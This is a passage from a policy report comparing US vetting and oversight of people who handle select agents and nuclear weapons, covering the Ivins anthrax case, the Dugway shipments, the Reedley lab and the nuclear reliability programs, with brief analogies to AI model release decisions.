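One advantage of leaving the judgment to the employer is that a supervisor sees the scientist every day and may notice a change long before it appears in any database. But the employer also needs the scientist's work, and a laboratory director may be reluctant to report someone on whom a large grant depends. Peer reporting has a similar weakness, since a colleague must be willing to risk someone's career over what may be only a bad month.

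Anyone with unescorted access to the smallpox virus also needs a Top Secret security clearance, so both the institution and the government judge their character.

Tier 1 laboratories also need stronger physical security. They must have at least three barriers between the outside and the agent. Guards or police must be able to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until help arrives. Outside working hours, the institution must limit access to people whom the responsible official or a deputy has specifically approved. These measures limit what a badly chosen employee can do alone at night, but do little to stop one from taking something during the working day.

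### Approving each transfer

Even registered laboratories must get authorization from CDC or APHIS before almost any shipment of an agent. The agency normally checks that both the sender and the recipient are registered for that agent. The authorization lasts 30 days and becomes void immediately if the facts behind it change, for instance if the recipient's certificate changes.

An approved person must pack the agent, and another must receive it. The recipient confirms its arrival to the government within two business days. If the package is more than 48 hours late, the recipient must report the delay immediately, so a theft in transit should be discovered within days. Sending a select agent to an unregistered person is punishable by up to five years in prison if the sender knew, or had reasonable cause to know, that the person was unregistered.

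A scientist visiting another registered institution can ask the government to share their approval with it for a set period, which avoids a second FBI check. If the scientist's home institution ends their access, its responsible official must tell the host institution immediately.

### Reporting thefts, losses and releases

A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately tell CDC or APHIS and a law enforcement agency, even if it has already found the missing material. It must submit a full written report within seven days. Laboratories must also report releases, which include escapes from primary containment and any accident that exposes a worker to an agent. CDC and APHIS report these notifications to Congress every year, as in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021).

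A laboratory must keep an inventory of the agents in long-term storage so that it can notice a loss. It must also audit the relevant part of the collection when that part moves, when something goes missing, or when the scientist in charge arrives or leaves.

Inventory checks work better for toxins than for living organisms. Weighing a toxin can show whether any is missing. Because bacteria multiply, someone could take a tiny sample from a growing culture and put the original back without changing the number of vials. Even a perfect inventory therefore does not prove that nobody has taken anything.

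### What the figures show

The Federal Select Agent Program gives these figures in its annual report for 2024, released in September 2025.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 230 |
| Share registered for Tier 1 agents | 52% |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Active individual security risk assessments | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 18 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
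| Reported releases | 273 |
| Security matters shared with the FBI | 14 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

The institution recovered the material in one of the nine losses, and the other eight were record-keeping problems. None of the releases caused illness or death or spread an agent outside a laboratory. The releases are mostly evidence about laboratory safety, since even careful, honest scientists can have accidents.

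The 8,902 assessments appear to count everyone with a current approval, not just the people who applied in 2024. Approvals last up to three years, so perhaps 3,000 people went through the check that year. With 18 denials, the denial rate would be about 0.6%, which is still very low but higher than the 0.2% calculated from all 8,902 assessments.

A low rate shows that the check excludes few applicants. Even if all 18 were harmless, the program would have wrongly turned away few scientists. The rate does not show how many people the rules keep out in total. Because the disqualifiers are public, a scientist with a serious conviction may never apply, or a laboratory may not hire her.

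The rate also does not measure how many dangerous people were approved. Suppose that three of those 3,000 applicants planned to steal a pathogen and that none of them had a record. The FBI would approve all three, deny the same 18 people for other reasons, and report the same figures as if every applicant had been honest. The absence of reported thefts is a little more reassuring, but only to the extent that laboratories would notice a theft.

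### Renewal, revocation and appeal

Individual approvals and institutional certificates last at most three years, and people who want to stay in the program must go through the FBI check again. Between checks, the government can revoke an approval on the same grounds it can use to refuse one. A responsible official who ends someone's access must immediately tell CDC or APHIS and give the reasons, so that, for example, a person dismissed for threatening a colleague does not automatically keep a valid federal approval.

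An institution that loses its registration must stop using the agents at once, secure them, and follow the government's instructions for disposing of them. The agencies rarely take away a registration. In 2024 they had two institutions on corrective action plans and referred one to APHIS's enforcement staff.

Institutions have 30 days to appeal a denial, suspension or revocation, and individuals have 180 days to appeal a decision about their access. The appeal must be in writing and state its factual basis. A denial or revocation against an institution stays in force during the appeal, so a slow appeal harms the laboratory rather than the public. Under CDC's rules, the Secretary of Health and Human Services makes the final decision on appeals, so the department reviews its own work. Still, refused applicants can formally appeal, whereas Anthropic's published instructions mention no appeal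 process.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2024, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024) proposed changes to the agent list and to the program's other rules. The final rule that December covered only the list, and CDC deferred the other changes.

Select agents still turn up in places where nobody knew they were. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), an account by a training company, reports that unregistered facilities have found select agents at least 100 times since 2003. Some belonged to scientists who had left, and others had labels with outdated names. On September 8, 2026, CDC and APHIS proposed a dedicated form for reporting such finds. CDC would also state explicitly that anyone holding an unregistered agent must report it immediately, whether or not they already have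 a registration. The public had until November 9 to comment. The change would help the government count forgotten samples, but only if someone finds them and reports them honestly.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. A House bill from October 2025 would make distributors of "highly pathogenic agents" keep electronic logbooks of each buyer's identity, location and intended use, according to congress.wiki's *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2025* (2025). A 2026 bill of the same name would also require logbooks. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a broader bill on biosecurity oversight. Evans, Lim and Jeffery welcomed it in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (2026) because they think the United States still lacks clear, accountable oversight of biological risks.

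A July 2026 Trump administration policy ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more harmful or contagious. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. It restricts which experiments the government will fund but does not change who may hold a select agent. It applies only to federally supported work, though the administration plans to explore controls on privately funded research.

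## How pathogen controls failed

US controls on dangerous pathogens have failed in at least three cases that are publicly documented in detail, none of which federal laboratory inspectors discovered. A scientist with approved access to anthrax probably mailed it to journalists and senators. For more than a decade, an Army laboratory shipped live anthrax that it had certified as dead. A man kept thousands of vials of biological material in a warehouse in a small California town whose officials did not know he was there.

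### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died, 17 others fell ill, and about 10,000 more took antibiotics in case they had been exposed. After seven years, the FBI and postal inspectors concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years at USAMRIID, the Army's main biodefense laboratory.

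The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case against Ivins. Genetic tests that scientists developed during the investigation traced the spores to one flask, which Ivins had created in 1997 and looked after. Investigators ruled out everyone else who could have reached that flask or the samples Ivins had sent from it to two other laboratories. Shortly before each mailing, Ivins had been alone late at night in the laboratory where he kept the flask. He had not worked such hours before, did not do so again, and could not explain them. He also had a motive, because his vaccine program was in danger of closing before the attacks and revived after them.

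Some of the other evidence is weaker, because investigators who spend years searching one man's life will probably find some odd coincidences. The sender used a mailbox outside an office of a sorority that Ivins had been obsessed with since college, and bold letters in the notes resembled a code in a book that he later threw away. Steven Hatfill, a former USAMRIID researcher, had also looked suspicious. His work had given him access to the same strain, and in 2001 he filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic used against anthrax. But he had a persistent infection, and investigators eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

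Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment, so no court ever tested the evidence. The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review its scientific methods. In February 2011, the council's committee confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which USAMRIID held. But it found that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The Washington Times (2011) reported that the committee's chair called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated".

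The FBI replied that it had relied on traditional detective work as well as science. It had, but the detective work depended partly on the science, because investigators used the flask to decide whose alibis to check. If the genetic link is less certain than they thought, more people could have sent the letters, and ruling out everyone else with access to the flask is weaker evidence against Ivins. He is still the most likely sender on the public evidence.

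### The warning signs that screeners missed

In 2009, a federal judge authorized a separate review of Ivins' mental health. The nine-member Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, concluded in March 2011 that his history should have kept him away from anthrax from the start.

CBS News' *Panel* reported that Ivins had left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms. He did name a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before the laboratory hired him in 1980, and he signed several waivers of his medical privacy, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. In his final months at the laboratory, colleagues saw his health decline and saw a black eye from a drunken fall, but they did not report what they saw.

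The FBI's check for disqualifiers would not have caught Ivins. It did not exist in 2001, and he presumably passed it later, because he kept his access to the Ames strain until November 2007. Commitment to a mental institution is a disqualifier, but seeing a psychiatrist is not, and nobody committed Ivins until July 2008, after he had threatened to kill people. Reynolds recounted in *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (2011) that the panel believed only this commitment had prevented a mass shooting. According to the Department of Justice, Ivins had also burgled two sorority houses, but he was apparently never convicted of either burglary. The Army granted him a security clearance in 2004, three years after the attacks, and had no duty to reinvestigate him periodically until 2009.

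The panel also concluded that Ivins was guilty, but this conclusion should carry less weight than its findings about his screening. Nobody argued Ivins' side, and the panel's chairman had consulted with the FBI on the case, though the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) suggested that the panel's review might be the closest substitute for a trial. In The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*, the forensic psychiatrist Annette Hanson objected that the panel had inferred guilt partly from a psychological profile, which most courts would not admit as evidence. However, the panel's members did not believe that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

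Unlike any screener, the panel had sealed medical records, obtained by court order, and knew whom the FBI blamed. Many harmless people have had psychiatric trouble, so Ivins' psychiatric history looks decisive only in hindsight. If one in 20 (an invented rate) of the roughly 8,900 people currently approved to work with select agents have had such trouble, excluding them all would remove about 445 people, nearly all of them harmless, and would give the rest a strong reason to avoid treatment.

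A narrower lesson holds whether or not Ivins was guilty. When an applicant names a psychiatrist and signs a waiver, somebody should call her.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

Researchers who develop vaccines and detection equipment often need anthrax that is dead but otherwise intact. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, produced it by exposing live spores to gamma radiation. Staff tested each batch for survivors and, if they found none, issued a "death certificate". Dead anthrax is exempt from the select agent rules, so recipients of a certified batch did not need registration, FBI checks or approval for the shipment.

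On May 22, 2015, a private company told CDC that it had found live spores in one of these shipments. Dugway had produced 86 certified batches since 2004 and still had 33 of them. Staff retested those 33 with a newly developed method and found live spores in 17, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). Samples from the 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

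The Defense Department's early count, which U.S. Forces Korea published, was 86 laboratories, but officials expected it to rise as CDC traced samples that recipients had passed on. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, later put the number of shipments at 575 in a report on the Pentagon's laboratories. The concentrations of live spores were very low, and nobody fell ill. More than 30 people took antibiotics as a precaution, according to Army Times (2016).

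In July 2015, Pentagon reviewers blamed irradiation that did not kill all the anthrax spores and testing that missed the survivors, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. In December, the Army's investigators found problems with both the irradiation and the testing but could not identify a single cause.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. A laboratory can be certain that a batch contains no live spores only by testing all of it, which uses up the batch. If it tests a random fraction *f* of a batch containing *n* live spores, the chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a 5% sample, that chance is about 36% if the batch contains 20 live spores and 95% if it contains one. These figures hold only if the test detects every live spore in the sample. The Army's investigators thought that spores damaged by radiation might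 repair themselves later, in which case a properly run test could find no live spores in a batch that later had some.

The laboratory's staff and managers also failed. The Army's investigators described a culture of complacency there dating back to at least 2008. Some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced the data behind death certificates, and managers had played down earlier mishaps or blamed them on other organizations. An earlier Pentagon investigation had found a 20% failure rate in the laboratory's own records, according to Army Times.

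The Army recommended considering action against 12 people but concluded that no individual or institution was directly responsible for the shipments. In July, Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work had called the shipments "a massive institutional failure". His description seems closer to the evidence. Gaps in the science may explain why a single batch passed its test, but managers who knew that the process often failed had good reason to distrust the certificates.

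Inspections missed the problem. Inspectors came every two or three years and checked written procedures and the state of the rooms, but not how the laboratory produced its anthrax. Laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and tended to cut back their work with select agents while inspectors were there. CDC suspended Dugway's registration only in August 2015, after Army investigators found contamination outside the equipment meant to contain it.

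The select agent rules strictly limited who could receive live anthrax, but the sender decided whether a sample was live. An AI developer has similar discretion when it uses its own tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to offer to everyone. If an unsafe model passes those tests, even excellent vetting of recipients makes no difference, because anyone can use the model without applying.

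### The unregistered laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse wall, which violated the city's building code. She went inside and found laboratory equipment, dangerous chemicals and freezers holding thousands of vials, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee In-Depth Video Outlining Investigation into Biolab in Reedley California* (2023). Some labels were in a code that nobody ever deciphered.

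The select agent program had never assessed the laboratory, because its operators had never applied. They may not have needed to, since the pathogens that officials publicly identified from the labels included HIV, hepatitis viruses and malaria, none of which is a select agent. However, workers clearing the building found a freezer marked "Ebola", which is a select agent, with sealed silver bags inside. CDC would not test unmarked vials, although the city offered to pay, according to the House committee's report as quoted by Townhall (2023). As a result, nobody has established whether the laboratory broke the select agent rules.

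The committee, which focuses on rivalry with China, published its report in November 2023. It found "significant gaps in our nation's defenses and pathogen-related regulations" (quoted in the Washington Free Beacon) and urged Congress to find and close them. It also sharply criticized the CDC, arguing that no law appeared to stop the agency from testing unlabeled samples. The committee said that without test results it lacked "the ability to fully answer essential questions" (Han, South China Morning Post).

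CDC told Newsweek that the report contained numerous inaccuracies, and that the agency had no authority to investigate the building or seize samples on its own initiative. Both sides may be right about the law, because CDC could lack the power to enter a private warehouse and still be free to test a vial that the city handed over. If so, Congress would have to grant the power to enter, but CDC could have run the tests without any new law.

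Federal agents arrested Jia Bei Zhu in October 2023 in connection with the laboratory, according to *U.S. Representatives unveil illegal Reedley lab investigation report* (Office of Rep. Jim Costa, 2023). The initial charges were selling misbranded medical tests, including COVID-19 tests, and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. They did not include illegal possession of a select agent.

Zhu had been convicted by August 2026, when the court delayed his sentencing to allow a motion for a new trial (ABC30, *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed*, 2026). The court delayed sentencing again in October (KMJ, *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley*, 2026). On November 9, almost four years after Harper noticed the hose, state health officials were due to remove the last materials from the building for destruction (KMJ, *Remaining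 Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today*, 2026).

More thorough checks on applicants would not have found this laboratory. Some members of Congress want distributors to keep logbooks of buyers, which might have revealed the laboratory if its operators had bought pathogens from a distributor and somebody had read the logbook.

### How DNA companies screen their customers

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order and, like developers that offer models online, have to tell honest strangers from dangerous ones. A careful company compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible use for it. US government guidance from 2010, revised in 2023, recommends both checks but does not require either. Companies have done poorly when tested. In 2006, the Guardian newspaper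 bought a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA by mail from a British supplier that had not checked who was buying. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that they had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies and that 36 had shipped them. The researchers meant no harm, so a company that had investigated them properly might reasonably have approved the order. But because nearly every company shipped, most probably would not have stopped a buyer with worse intentions.

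### What auditors found, and what changed

After Dugway, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) counted 21 incidents from 2003 through 2015 in which laboratories wrongly believed they had killed a pathogen. The select agent program had initially identified only 10 of them, partly because its reporting form had no question about them. The program also enforced its rules unevenly. It referred incidents at various laboratories for investigation, but not two 2014 incidents at the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CDC.

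GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) returned to that conflict of interest. CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that their joint program regulates, and the report found that the program had not assessed the risks of this arrangement. The program also had not formally assessed which laboratory activities were the most dangerous, so inspectors might have been concentrating on the wrong ones. In Great Britain, an independent health and safety agency oversees laboratories. Regulators there and in Canada also cover all potentially hazardous pathogens, which would include those on the Reedley labels.

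The agencies accepted GAO's recommendations and made several changes.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Agencies could inspect their own laboratories | Since December 2017, CDC leads inspections of APHIS laboratories and APHIS leads inspections of CDC laboratories |
| Inspections did not focus on the greatest risks | By September 2020, the program was scheduling inspections using scores for each institution's size, agents and past violations |
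| Failures to kill a pathogen were hard to count | Since November 2017, the reporting form has listed them as a type of incident |
| Enforcement was inconsistent | In September 2017, the program adopted written criteria for referring violations |
| Inspectors had gaps in their training | In September 2020, the program developed 12 courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones |

GAO has closed every recommendation from both audits as implemented, but that does not show that inspectors now find more problems. Having the two agencies inspect each other's laboratories is also a fairly modest reform, because each knows the other will soon inspect it in return. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations about independence, and the program later planned to have an independent board assess the risk regularly.

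### Whether the rules stop more than the public sees

A defender of the program could fairly object that these cases are a biased sample. The public hears about an anthrax letter but not about a would-be thief who sees the locks and gives up. The government may also keep successful investigations secret to protect its informants.

Little public evidence supports this defense. The program's yearly counts of denials and of security matters shared with the FBI do not show whether any of the people involved was dangerous. The number of places holding select agents may be better evidence. GAO counted 276 laboratories in 2017, and the program had 230 registered institutions in 2024. If the counts are comparable, the number fell by about a sixth, which probably means fewer potential insiders, whether or not the rules caused the fall.

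No publicly known attack since 2001 has used a pathogen stolen from a registered US laboratory, which also gives defenders of the rules some evidence of deterrence, but not much. Such attacks were rare before the current rules too. If they would happen at random about once every 25 years without the rules, the chance of a 25-year period without one would be e^−1, or about 37%. If the rules stopped every attack, that chance would be 100%, so such a period is less than three times as likely under perfect rules as under useless ones.

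The evidence on detection is less favorable. A customer discovered the live anthrax from Dugway, and a city employee discovered the Reedley laboratory. Famous failures are a poor guide, since problems that inspectors catch early rarely become famous. GAO's 21 incidents are a somewhat fairer sample, and the program initially identified fewer than half of them.

Deliberate tests would produce better evidence, as they have for DNA companies. The government could submit fake applications with false references, or ask volunteers in approved laboratories to show agreed warning signs, then publish the share that reviewers and colleagues caught.

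## How nuclear personnel are kept under review, and what that missed

The select agent rules leave most of the judgment about a scientist's character to her employer. For nuclear work, US agencies have detailed procedures for making that judgment, and officials repeat the review for as long as the person holds the job. They read medical records, look at debts, order unannounced drug tests and expect colleagues to report one another.

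The Defense Department runs the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) for people who control, handle or guard nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, whose laboratories and factories design and build the weapons, runs the Human Reliability Program (HRP). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators of civilian nuclear power plants to screen everyone who enters protected areas without an escort, and to test them for drugs and alcohol.

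### One technician in the Energy Department's program

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, a technician who applies for a job handling plutonium at a weapons plant needs a Q clearance, a high-level security clearance that involves a federal background investigation. She must also sign waivers that let officials collect and share information about her. If she refuses, her application stops.

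A nuclear worker's supervisor reviews what he personally knows about her. The rule lists many warning signs, including deceit, arrests, threats, heavy drinking, repeated money trouble, hostility toward colleagues and the appearance of unusual stress. The last item is any circumstances that "tend to show that the individual is not reliable", which could cover almost anything.

A physician and a psychologist then assess her. Neither may begin until her employer has sent them an analysis of the job's tasks, because having a tremor or taking sleeping pills matters more in some jobs than in others. The psychologist gives her a validated psychological test and interviews her. She also takes drug and alcohol tests, and for some positions she must pass a counterintelligence evaluation, which can include a polygraph.

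A management official at the site weighs the results, and a security specialist reads her file. The site's senior federal manager or a designee then decides whether to certify her. Officials must resolve any doubt against the candidate under the rule, so the Energy Department accepts more wrongful refusals to reduce wrongful approvals.

Certification lasts 12 months at most. Each year the same people repeat their reviews, though the psychologist normally gives the written test only every third year. The technician takes random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and if she doesn't appear within two hours of being called, the site treats it as a refusal.

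Between reviews, most of the information about certified workers has to come from the workers themselves and the people around them. Workers must immediately tell the site's medical staff about any physical or mental condition that requires treatment or medication. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see the medical staff in person before returning to normal duties. They must also report any certified colleague whose behavior suggests a problem.

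Suppose a colleague reports that a worker has been drinking heavily. If the worker's supervisor reasonably believes she is no longer reliable, he must take her off the work at once, bar her from the plutonium areas even under escort, and tell the management official within 24 hours. She gets written notice within five business days. Under the rule, her removal is a precaution, not a finding that she is unfit, and is not in itself a reason to cut her pay.

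The management official can send the employee back to work with a written explanation. Otherwise he writes up the case for the certifying official, who can reinstate her, keep her off the job until she completes treatment, or recommend permanent removal. She may return if she completes an approved rehabilitation program, and she is then subject to unannounced tests for the next three years.

If the site's manager revokes her certification, he must normally give her his reasons in writing. She has 20 working days to ask him to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing she can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and, as far as national security permits, cross-examine the people who spoke against her. But she has to show that the decision was clearly wrong or that her circumstances are extraordinary. The judge must resolve doubts against her and will not consider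 evidence that she has reformed since the manager's decision. Either side can then take the case to an under secretary.

### How the military and the power plants do it

| | Defense Department | Energy Department | Civilian plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A certifying official, normally the commander | The site's senior federal manager or a designee | The operator's reviewing official |
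| Psychological test for every newcomer | Not required | Required | Required |
| Routine review | Continuing observation; new background investigation every five years | Full review every year | Supervisor's review every year; criminal and credit checks every five years, or three for sensitive jobs |
| Check on a removal | A separate reviewing official examines every case | Hearing, if the person asks | Independent internal review, if the person asks |

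The military relies more on one person's judgment. The Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022) requires the certifying official to interview each candidate personally. It covers nine subjects, from debts to misuse of computers, and for each one lists facts that should worry or reassure the official. Unpaid bills after a divorce, for example, count less against a candidate than unpaid bills from gambling. The official then makes an "overall common sense judgment".

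The manual also lists six grounds for mandatory removal, which ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) repeated for job seekers. Five are fairly ordinary: dealing in drugs, severe substance use disorder, failing treatment for alcohol use disorder, losing a security clearance, and ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks. The sixth is the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person, which lets the commander remove anyone he no longer trusts, even though it is listed as a mandatory ground.

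A commander who is unsure about someone can suspend them for three months, and can extend the suspension in three-month steps up to a total of one year. If he decides to remove them permanently, which the military calls decertification, he must give written reasons within 15 working days. A decertified person can return only if the problem no longer exists and the head of the service or agency approves.

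At power plants, the employer does the vetting under federal rules. *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the operator to verify a newcomer's identity and check three years of work history, credit, criminal record and references from people outside the family. A psychologist sets a threshold for each scale of a standard test and interviews anyone whose scores suggest trouble, and everyone in the most sensitive jobs. Those jobs include administering the plant's computer networks. The screening rules also cover people who could harm the plant remotely.

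The civilian rules contain some sensible provisions that the better-known military program lacks or handles less explicitly. Before getting access, workers must pass an exam on recognizing dangerous behavior, and they normally take a refresher every year. If a worker reports an arrest, the reviewing official must reconsider the worker's access that same day. Anyone refused access at one plant cannot enter another, even under escort, without completing the full initial screening. The operator must also vet the people who do the screening, including the psychologists. At least every 31 days, a manager must reapprove the list of people who may enter each vital area and remove anyone who no longer needs to go there, even if they are trustworthy.

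Drug and alcohol testing at the plants falls under a separate fitness-for-duty rule, 10 CFR Part 26. The NRC's *Access Authorization* describes random and follow-up testing as a major part of its program. Part 26 has long required each operator to run at least half as many random tests each year as it has covered workers. At that minimum, if each test is an independent draw, a worker has about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of going a year without one. Energy Department workers must be tested at least once a year, which makes occasional drug use riskier for them.

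### The two-person rule

Every check described so far is meant to predict what someone will do. The two-person rule gives some protection when the prediction is wrong. It requires at least two authorized people to be present wherever a person alone could tamper with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

The Air Force went further with its land-based missiles. In *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986), the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams wrote that even after the authorization code arrived, four officers in two separate underground control centers had to decide to launch, and any other center in the squadron could send a command to stop them. Controls on shorter-range weapons were looser, and he thought commanders would loosen them further in a crisis.

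If one certified person in 1,000 would sabotage a weapon, and pairs form at random, the chance that both members of a pair would do so is one in a million. That thousandfold reduction in risk is far larger than any psychological test achieves.

However, the calculation assumes that the two people are independent, and they may not be. They may be friends, one may be afraid of the other, or an outsider may threaten both. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a Belfast bank whose vault would open only if two managers worked together. In 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, who then helped them steal £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of being in on the robbery, and a court acquitted him, but the two-person control had failed either way.

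So the two-person rule still needs some vetting. The Defense Department lets people start work on an interim certification before their background investigations are finished, but it forbids commanders to pair two of them in a two-person team. Judging character correctly also matters less when other controls are strong. Before Energy Department managers add a new kind of position to their reliability program, they must consider whether stricter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary. If so, they must use those controls where practicable.

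### What the removal rates show

Abrams collected the Pentagon's annual figures for the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) and extended them to 1990 in a later paper (Abrams 1991, in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*).

| Year | People in the program | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
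| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

From 1975 through 1990 the services removed 66,133 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals, and mental, physical or character traits for 20%. Courts-martial, convictions and contempt for authority made up 16%, poor attitude 15%, alcohol about 11% and negligence 8%.

These rates are far higher than the select agent program's denial rate of well under 1%, even though everyone counted here had already passed the initial screening. This is decent evidence that continuing evaluation finds problems that a one-time check misses.

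Abrams attributed the fall in the 1980s mainly to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the military adopted in 1981. He saw no evidence that commanders had become lax, though laxer commanders would also have produced a falling rate. The 1990 figure does not support his further claim that the nuclear forces contained at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time. It includes people with a poor attitude or a record of careless work, who were not necessarily unstable, and it counts people whom commanders found and removed over the year, not those still on the job.

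The number of unfit people still on the job depends on how good the reviewers are. If all 1,900 removals in 1990 were justified, and reviewers caught 95% of the people they should have removed, they missed 100. If they caught half, they missed 1,900, and if they caught a tenth, they missed 17,100. The official count would be the same in each case, as with the select agent program's denials. A rise in removals could mean either that more people are unfit or that commanders are looking harder.

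A 1980 Defense Department survey measured drug use across the military independently of these reviews. Of more than 15,000 randomly selected service members, 27% had used drugs in the previous 30 days. Between 1975 and 1984, commanders removed about 1,700 people a year from the PRP for drug abuse, or 1.5% of those in it. Even if nuclear personnel used drugs at only a tenth of the military-wide rate, about 3,000 of them would have done so in any given month. Many were probably occasional marijuana users whom commanders could lawfully keep, but the comparison still suggests that reviewers were missing a lot of drug use.

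In one case from that period, a couple who sold marijuana in an Army nuclear missile battalion told investigators that 125 others in the unit used it. Twenty-three of those 125 were in the PRP and stayed in it because the Army lacked hard evidence against them.

Abrams' series ends in 1990. The services still send the Pentagon yearly counts of certifications and removals, but the newer counts may not be comparable with the old ones. For example, the Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5510.35C* (2016) abolished temporary decertification and changed the timetable for suspensions. Those changes could alter the number of recorded removals even if personnel behaved the same.

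### Four failures

At the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, 1,024 people held PRP certification around 1990. In January 1989, an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower there. For several weeks he had been talking about suicide and claiming to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody had reported it. In July, a missile technician from one of the submarines suffocated an elderly couple. In August, police arrested a commander who had led a submarine group at Bangor, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death. In January 1990, another missile technician shot dead two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself.

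The Navy had certified all four men, and according to Abrams, recent reviews had found no reason to remove any of them. The Navy then discovered that the last killer had been known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, though his superiors had heard none of it. Nobody used or damaged a nuclear weapon in any of these cases, but the program is meant to identify people like this before they can.

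In March 2016, the Air Force began investigating drug use among airmen who guarded nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The Associated Press, which obtained the records, reported in 2018 that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen and that courts-martial had convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD. Prosecutors did not accuse any of them of taking drugs on duty.

Routine drug tests could not have caught the LSD use, because the Pentagon had dropped LSD from its standard tests in 2006 to save money, after finding only four positive results in 2.1 million samples over the previous three years. That low rate was weak evidence that the test was unnecessary, because the testing had partly caused it. Fewer people take a drug when they know a test will reveal it. A slip on social media eventually exposed the airmen.

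In January 2014, the Air Force announced that investigators looking into drug possession had come across cheating by missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Officers had been texting one another the answers to a monthly exam. By the end of the month, the Air Force had suspended 92 of them, nearly half of the base's launch officers, on suspicion of cheating or failing to report it.

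The cheating case is unusually good evidence about peer reporting, because so many people had a duty to report. If each of 92 officers had independently had at least a 5% chance of reporting the cheating, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been less than 1%, so their decisions were evidently not independent. Once most of a group goes along with something, reporting it means accusing one's friends, and adding more colleagues who could report does little good.

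Passing the exam required 90%, but commanders had expected perfect scores and used them in deciding promotions. The Air Force removed nine of the base's leaders from their posts that March and changed the exam to pass or fail, which took away much of the reason to cheat.

On August 5, 2014, someone at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium opened a valve and drained about 65,000 liters of oil that lubricated the steam turbine. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically. Repairs took until December, and estimates of the cost exceeded €100 million. The turbine stands outside the nuclear part of the plant, so no radiation escaped.

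The operator, Electrabel, concluded that somebody had done it deliberately, and it was almost certainly an insider. Investigators have not publicly identified a culprit. Everyone who could reach the valve had presumably passed the plant's screening, and those checks did not rule out enough people to find the saboteur afterward. Electrabel then installed more cameras and stopped people from entering some areas alone. These measures make sense when an operator knows that one of its approved workers is dangerous but not which one.

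### Why colleagues say nothing

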